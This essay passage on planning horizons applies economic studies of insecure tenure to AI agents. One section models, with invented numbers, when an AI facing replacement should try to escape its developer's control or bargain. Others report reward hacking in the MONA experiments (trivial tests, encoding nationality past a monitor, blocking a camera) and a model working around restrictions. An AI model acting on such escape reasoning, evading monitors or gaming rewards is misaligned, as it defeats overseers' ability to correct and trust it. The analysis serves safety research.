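Comparisons between plots of land come closer to isolating the effect of the owner's time horizon. *Hazards of Expropriation* (Jacoby, Li and Rozelle, 2002) studies farmers in north-east China, where village leaders periodically reassign collectively owned plots and farmers do not know when they will lose theirs. It uses a 1995 survey of 727 households in 31 villages to estimate the hazard of reassignment for each plot, and compares this with the farmer's use of organic fertiliser, such as manure and decayed plants. One application can improve the soil for four or five years, whereas chemical fertiliser helps for a single season.

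A higher hazard significantly reduces the use of organic fertiliser. A simpler comparison gives a similar result. Among 108 households that farmed both a private plot, which leaders rarely interfere with, and a collective one, farmers used more organic fertiliser on the private plot but no more chemical fertiliser. Differences in health, income or skill between households cannot explain this, because the same household farmed both plots. But private plots also carry other rights, such as the freedom to rent them out, so Jacoby and colleagues regard this comparison as circumstantial.

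They use an estimated hazard of reassignment because the time a farmer has held a plot is a poor guide to its security. Long possession may mean that the plot is safe, or that its reassignment is overdue. Fertility may also lead farmers both to fight harder to keep a plot and to invest more in it.

The farmer in this study survives losing the plot and usually farms other land, so the hazard applies only to the plot. In the model, a farmer keeps adding organic matter until its yearly return, per unit of cost, falls to r + h + δ, where r is the discount rate, h is the hazard of losing the plot and δ is now the rate at which the organic matter wears out. With r at 5 per cent and δ at 20 per cent, a 10 per cent hazard raises the required return from 25 to 35 per cent. For an improvement that never wears out, the same hazard would triple the required return, from 5 to 15 per cent. Organic matter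 is therefore a fairly insensitive test of the effect of insecurity, which may discourage longer-lasting investments much more.

Studies disagree about the size of the damage. Jacoby and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing tenure in this region would improve efficiency only minimally. Leight (2013), in *Reallocating wealth?*, uses the history of earlier reassignments to estimate the effect of present insecurity. She finds that a greater chance of losing a plot lowers farm inputs and output by about one standard deviation, which she considers a large loss. Her method assumes that earlier reassignments affect farming today only through present insecurity. This assumption would be wrong if, for instance, villages that often reassigned land were also badly run in other ways.

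Insecure owners could also invest more, if visible use of the land strengthened their claim to it. In *Property rights, tenure security, and forest investment incentives*, Yi and Kohlin look for this motive among 3,180 households in eight Chinese provinces during a reform of forest ownership, and find that households did not invest to make their tenure more secure.

### Longer lives, schooling and saving

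If mortality risk shortens people's horizons, they should invest more when they expect to live longer. This is hard to test because whatever lengthens life usually improves health and income too. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009), in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, point out that comparisons between countries, which have given conflicting results, rely heavily on changes in infant mortality. Those deaths occur before school begins, so they do not affect how long a schoolchild can expect to benefit from education. Diseases such as malaria are hard to use as evidence because they also keep children out of school.

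Studying deaths in childbirth avoids both problems, since these deaths come after schooling and directly affect only women. In Sri Lanka, maternal deaths fell from 1.8 to 0.5 per 100 live births between 1946 and 1953, as the government expanded maternity care, provided free ambulances and controlled malaria. This added about 1.5 years, or 4.1 per cent, to the time a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before the age of 65. The fall varied across the country's 19 districts, and Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney test whether girls' education rose more, relative to boys', in districts where maternal deaths fell more.

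They estimate that the change raised girls' literacy by about 1 percentage point, or 2.5 per cent, and their schooling by 0.17 years, or 4 per cent. Each extra year of expected life added about 0.11 years of schooling. They calculate that the gain in life expectancy was equivalent to lowering a constant yearly risk of death from 1.10 to 0.93 per cent, which should affect behaviour as much as an equal fall in the discount rate. For someone who otherwise discounts at 5 per cent a year, this lengthens the effective horizon by only about 3 per cent, from 16.4 to 16.9 years. The 4 per cent rise in schooling is therefore not small relative to the change in horizon.

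Several checks support this interpretation. The improvement had no significant effect on the literacy of women who were already too old for school. Fewer girls lost their mothers, but this would explain only about half of the gain in literacy, even if no motherless girl learned to read and losing a mother had no effect on boys' literacy. Progress against other diseases did not generally raise girls' literacy more than boys'.

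The estimates are nevertheless imprecise. The literacy result narrowly misses significance at the 5 per cent level, and its margin of error grows considerably after accounting for how much the result depends on individual districts. The figure for years of schooling comes from a 1971 census in which 23 per cent of people have no schooling data, and the effect appears only after a statistical correction for the missing answers. Safer childbirth may also have changed how many children girls expected to have, which could itself make schooling more or less worthwhile. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney have no data on what parents believed, but they argue that parents would have noticed the near-disappearance of a danger that had killed roughly 9 per cent of women over their lifetimes.

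Baranov and Kohler (2018), in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, study the role of beliefs in Malawi by comparing places where AIDS treatment became available at different times. Where treatment was available, people saved more and spent more on education, and their children received more schooling.

The increase in schooling follows from a longer horizon, but the increase in saving does not necessarily. A longer retirement is a reason to save, as in Bommier's calculations, but more years of earning are a reason to spend. The Malawian evidence shows that the reason to save was stronger there, but the balance could differ elsewhere.

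An earlier version of the study reports that the effects were particularly strong among people without HIV. Treatment could not have improved their own health directly, and the study also rules out a lighter burden of caring for sick relatives as the explanation. It attributes the change to people believing they were less likely to die. If that is right, this belief led people to plan further ahead, even where their current health stayed the same.

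The Chinese, Sri Lankan and Malawian studies all support the claim that people gather less when they expect to lose the benefits. But they concern soil, schooling and savings, and none of them tests whether insecurity makes people take sooner.

### An AI system that expects replacement

An AI system that expects its developer to replace or retrain it could be in a similar position to the owner of an insecure oilfield. If its present goals will not survive the change, it may have reason to act on them while it can. The following example uses invented numbers.

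Suppose a system with γ = 0.99 earns 1 unit of reward per step until its developer replaces it, after which it gets nothing. It can try to escape the developer's control now, with a 20 per cent chance of success, or in 20 steps, when better skills and access will have raised the chance to 80 per cent. If it succeeds, it earns 1 unit per step forever, and if it fails, the developer replaces it immediately. The table gives the value of each plan.

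| Chance of replacement per step | Never try | Try after 20 steps | Try now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 83.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 70.2 | 20 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 16.2 | 20 |

A system that is safe from replacement never tries to take power, because it has too much to lose. If it has a 1 per cent chance of being replaced at each step, it waits until it is better prepared. At 10 per cent, it has only a 12 per cent chance of lasting 20 steps, so it tries at once despite the poor odds. The attempt is worth the risk because success, like the protective work in the previous section, would remove the hazard.

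One objection is that an early system would have almost no chance of success. Trying now is better than never trying only if the chance of success exceeds (1−γ)/(1−β). This threshold is 50 per cent at a hazard of 1 per cent, 9.2 per cent at a hazard of 10 per cent, and 2 per cent at a hazard of 50 per cent. It never falls below 1 per cent, so a system with a 0.5 per cent chance would not try, however soon it expected to be replaced. The objection is weaker if the system wants something it cannot get under its developer's control. If success brought ten times its present reward, each threshold would be a tenth as high.

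A second objection is that the system may not care what happens after its replacement. If it values nothing after the date when the developer would have replaced it, escaping gains it no extra time that it values. With a 10 per cent hazard, trying now would then be worth 20 per cent of 9.2 units, which is less than doing nothing. The system also has no need to hurry if it cares about a lasting result and expects its successor to pursue that result equally well. The case for haste therefore requires a system that cares about the later period and expects its successor to have different aims.

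Such a system might also bargain. Its developer could offer it something it values in return for revealing its aims and giving up any attempt to escape. The offer has to be worth more than the system's best alternative, which is worth 100 units with no hazard, 70.2 at a hazard of 1 per cent and 20 at 10 per cent. A system that expects to be replaced will therefore accept a smaller offer, as well as act sooner. If it thinks the developer is only 50 per cent likely to keep its promise, the offer at the 10 per cent hazard has to be worth more than 40 units. A reward that comes after replacement has value only to a system that cares about that period, but any system that has a reason to hurry does care about it.

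The developer could instead replace its systems less often, but this may only postpone the attempt. In the example, lowering the hazard from 10 to 1 per cent makes the system wait 20 steps. It has an 82 per cent chance of lasting that long, and its overall chance of escaping rises from 20 to 65 per cent.

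## Planning with a shorter horizon when the model of the world is unreliable

A fast-changing world also makes an agent's knowledge out of date. Most agents in the earlier examples knew how their world worked, even if they could not predict what would happen next. A real agent has to estimate how its world works from experience, and if the world keeps changing, only recent experience is a good guide. It may therefore do better to plan as if it cared less about the distant future than it does.

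### Planning with few data

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the problem and is used to score policies, from the planning discount factor, which the agent uses to compute its policy. The agent estimates the transition rule from data and follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimate were exact. Jiang and colleagues show that this policy can score better when the planning discount factor is lower than the evaluation discount factor.

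For example, suppose a robot earns 0.5 units per step by staying put. It can instead take a trip, which uses one step and earns nothing during it. If the trip succeeds, the robot earns 1 unit per step forever afterwards, and if it fails, the robot earns nothing. The true chance of success is 40 per cent. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the trip is worth 39.6 units and staying is worth 50, so the robot should stay. But if it has seen only one trip, which succeeded, it estimates the chance of success at 100 per cent and the value of the trip at 99 units, so it goes. With a planning discount factor below 0.5 it would have stayed, because the trip would look worse than staying even if success were certain. A short horizon can also lead to the wrong choice. If the true chance were 80 per cent, the trip would be worth 79.2 units, and a robot that stayed would lose about 29 units.

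Jiang and colleagues' bound on the loss has one term for each kind of mistake. Let γ_e be the evaluation discount factor, γ the planning discount factor, R_max the highest possible reward and n the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. With probability at least 1−δ, the loss is at most

[ 1/(1−γ_e) − 1/(1−γ) ] × R_max + 2R_max/(1−γ)² × √( log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (2n) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the difference between the two effective horizons. It is the most the agent can lose by ignoring distant rewards, and it disappears when γ equals γ_e. The second term is the loss from errors in the model. It grows at least with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks as the agent collects more data.

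Π is the set of policies that are optimal under at least one possible transition rule, with the rewards held fixed. At γ = 0, the set contains only one policy (unless rewards tie), because the agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as γ rises, and with ten states and two actions it eventually contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible curve passes through every data point but predicts new ones badly. A planner with a higher γ chooses from more policies, so it is more likely to find one that looks good only because of accidents in the data.

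They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and two actions, using an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. For each world they generated 1,000 data sets of each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten steps. The best planning discount factor, averaged over worlds and data sets, rose with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. That gives an effective horizon of less than 3 steps, compared with 100 for the evaluation discount factor.

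These values probably depend heavily on the type of world. Each action in these random worlds can lead to five of the ten states, so a bad choice rarely has lasting effects. In a world with long corridors or permanent traps, ignoring distant rewards would do more harm. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that lowering the discount factor is not feasible when a task is long and rewards are rare.

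The bound is also too loose to show how far ahead an agent should plan. With as few data as in the experiment, it is smallest at γ = 0, although the best values were above 0.4. For a world of the same size and δ = 0.05, it is smallest at a horizon of 10 steps when n is about 11,000, and even then guarantees only that the loss is below 95 units out of a possible 100. (This calculation uses the largest possible number of policies.)

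The bound suggests how drift might affect planning. If the number of policies is fixed, the horizon that minimises the bound grows with the square root of n. When the world changes four times as often, an agent has about a quarter as many observations that are still valid, so this horizon halves. For an agent with no discounting of its own, a hazard four times as high would cut the effective horizon to a quarter. Jiang and colleagues assume a world that stays the same, so extending their bound to a changing one gives only a rough guide.

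### Planning windows in changing environments

Engineers face the same choice in model predictive control. The controller forecasts a fixed number of steps ahead, computes the best plan for that window, carries out the first action and then starts again. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (Nguyen, 2025) simulates such a controller in a system whose behaviour changes over time and measures how much worse it performs than a controller that has exact information about the future.

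With accurate forecasts, longer windows were better. When the forecasts of random disturbances had large errors, a window of 20 steps had the lowest extra cost in episodes of 100 steps. Nguyen also used a neural network to make the forecasts, and the best window became longer as they improved. After 50 training steps, when the forecasts were still poor, the extra cost was 27 with a window of 10 steps and 35 with a window of 100. After 50,000 training steps, it was 36 with the short window and less than 0.1 with the long one.

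Looking further ahead sometimes adds little. *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024) studies a class of changing decision processes in which a forecasting error matters exponentially less the further ahead the forecast looks. If the forecasts are accurate, a planning window that grows only with the logarithm of the total time is enough for the average loss per step to approach zero.

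Some methods use different horizons in different states. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets each state's planning horizon according to how much error the model accumulates around it. *AdaGamma* (2026) varies the discount factor between states, and notes that large discount factors require reliable long-term estimates, which are hard to obtain from noisy or sparse data.

Change can also favor a longer horizon. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* tests agents on three grid tasks. Effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best for collecting scattered rewards. In the third task, a large reward disappeared after a time limit, and a horizon of 128 steps worked best. An agent that collects the small nearby rewards first may reach the large one too late, so it has to look further ahead.

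An agent in the same paper combines estimates made with ten discount factors and learns how much weight to give each. It adapted to each new task and always learned to collect the large reward in the third task. But in five of the runs, it gave more weight to discount factors that did worse on that task when used alone, so its weights are not a reliable measure of the best horizon.

### Ignorance compared with danger

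An agent with a poor model of the world and an agent in danger may make the same choices today. Suppose both have a discount factor of 0.99 but plan with an effective discount factor of 0.891, one because it faces a hazard of 10 per cent per step and the other because it cannot predict further ahead. A perfect model would return the second agent to 0.99 but leave the first at 0.891, since the hazard would remain.

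The power-seeking theorems apply to the second agent's current choices, using its planning discount factor, as long as it follows the optimal policy for its estimated model. But the incentive is only temporarily weaker. In the earlier example of a twenty-step corridor with ten final states, raising the planning discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the share of goals that favour the corridor from 55 to 83.5 per cent. An agent that looked safe while it knew little could therefore start to gather options as its model improved, even if its goals stayed the same.

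The agent also has a reason to improve its model. Suppose the robot in the example above thinks that the trip's chance of success is equally likely to be 20 or 80 per cent, and that it can find out which by studying for some number of steps without reward. If it knew, it would make the trip when the chance was 80 per cent and stay when it was 20 per cent. At γ = 0.99, that is worth 64.6 units on average, while staying without studying is worth 50, so the robot will study for up to 25 steps. With a 10 per cent hazard that it cannot reduce, it would study for at most 1 step.

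Whether the agent acts on this reason depends on how it shortens its horizon. If it also uses a discount factor of 0.9 to decide whether to study, it will again study for only 1 step. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) reports a similar effect in experiments comparing agents that plan only for reward with agents that also value the information they would gain from observations. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agents that valued information succeeded more often in the two environments that required several observations, by 7 percentage points in one and 22 in the other. At 0.9 and 0.95, this advantage disappeared in both.

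Gathering information can also be a way of gathering power. Better sensors, access to private records and more computing time help an agent predict its world, and they are useful for many other purposes.

A controller that plans over a fixed window also has to give some value to the state in which the window ends. If that value is zero, the controller may use up everything it has by the last step. To prevent this, a designer can give value to fuel, money or equipment left at the end. The controller will then accumulate these things even though it doesn't look beyond the window.

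### Training for one step at a time

A designer may also want an agent to be short-sighted even when it can predict well. Long plans give an agent more opportunities for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that its designer would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which removes the incentive for reward hacks that take several steps.

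Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that raise the total of its present and future rewards. MONA trains it to maximise only the reward for the current step, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. An overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later and adds this approval to the reward, so that the agent can still carry out long tasks. The overseer must predict this usefulness rather than wait to see what happens. The agent therefore gains nothing from an early step that prepares a later reward hack unless that step looks good to the overseer.

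Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests that its code could easily pass. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

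In the second environment, a language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then used the summary to accept or reject the loan. The experimenters constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model avoided the monitor's penalties but conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary. When the experimenters changed the nationality and kept everything else the same, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA made decisions that did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

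The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 unit for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent could obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both blocks into the hole. Agents trained to look only one step ahead did not learn to do this, but agents with a longer optimisation horizon did. This result is the closest to power-seeking, because the agent gains by disabling what would stop it. None of the three environments tests whether an agent gathers general-purpose resources.

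MONA limits performance because the agent cannot learn a good strategy that the overseer does not recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. The overseer's approval can also be inaccurate. In the grid environment, agents given noisier approval needed a longer optimisation horizon to do the task well, but an intermediate horizon still allowed good performance without reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct these systems' reward hacks.

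### Long-run value in a short-horizon reward

One objection is that MONA moves the long horizon from the agent to the overseer. By the transfer result, an agent that looks only one step ahead can follow a patient agent's optimal policy if its rewards reflect the long-run value of each state. Approval is such a reward, so if an overseer approves of acquiring money or access because they will be useful later, the agent will learn to acquire them.

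Farquhar and colleagues intend part of this, since they want the agent to carry out long plans that the overseer understands. Safety depends on the source of the approval. In a further loan experiment, they replaced the overseer's prediction with the score that a second, frozen model achieved on the task. The trained model learned to convey nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summary, and the reward hack returned. If the approval depended entirely on real outcomes, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

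A second objection is that an agent's behaviour may have a longer horizon than its training. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained to predict one token at a time can still write coherent paragraphs. They also acknowledge that a model may have a "character" from earlier training that leads it to pursue reward hacks that MONA does not encourage. MONA removes one source of long-term plans, but the agent may have others. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of its current action.

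### Restricting long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory. They argue that agents that plan over long periods have an incentive to deceive people and to thwart human control. They doubt that tests would reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent, because an agent that expects to gain control later has a reason to behave well during a test.

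The proposal relies on the premise that patience strengthens power-seeking. It would let regulators act before there is evidence of harm, but they would need to recognise a long-term planning agent. A limit on the discount factor used in training would be easy to state, but a developer could easily evade it by rewarding intermediate steps, which would produce the same behaviour at a lower discount factor. A developer could also evade a limit on the length of training episodes by including an estimate of later success in the reward at the end of each episode.

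*Position* (2025) proposes another approach, in which regulation depends on the sequences of actions that agents carry out autonomously. Regulators could observe these without knowing how a developer had set the rewards. Such a rule would cover a short-sighted agent that works for days on a harmless task, but might miss a patient agent that takes only a few actions at a time. The two approaches therefore address different risks, and a short limit on autonomous action would mainly reduce the damage an agent could do before someone checked its work.

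### The horizons of current systems

The best-known measurements of AI systems' horizons concern the length of tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports a length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The figure refers to human working time, so a model may finish the same task much sooner.

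OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concerns models that can act autonomously for hours, days or weeks. During limited internal use, one such model kept working around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped. OpenAI paused access and later restored it with new safeguards that monitor the whole course of a task.

Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that developers might run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most", but not over a year. He therefore predicts by default that systems will learn to seek a high score by the end of that period. This would give them little reason to pursue power over many years. But many useful projects take much less than a week, and a system that acts every ten seconds takes about 60,000 actions in that time. It could spend a day gaining access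 or computing power and still have plenty of time to benefit. A system might also learn a longer-term goal if pursuing it happened to score well within a week.

Neither METR's measurements nor OpenAI's statement reveals a model's discount factor. A model may finish a long task because it values the final result, because training rewarded each intermediate step, or because it has learned to imitate people who finish what they start.

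The problem is more general, because the transfer result implies that an agent's behavior in one environment cannot reveal its discount factor unless its rewards are known. Changing the delays can help distinguish between possible discount factors. In the earlier example, an agent with γ = 0.9 and an agent with γ = 0.5 and adjusted rewards both took a one-step corridor. If the corridor is lengthened to ten steps, with the same reward per step as before, the first agent stays where it is because the final state is now too far away. The second still enters because it earns more per step in the corridor than by staying.

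A similar experiment on a language model would have to change how long the model waits for a result without changing anything else it values. This is difficult when nobody knows exactly what the model values. A model that recognised the experiment might also choose differently than it would in ordinary use.
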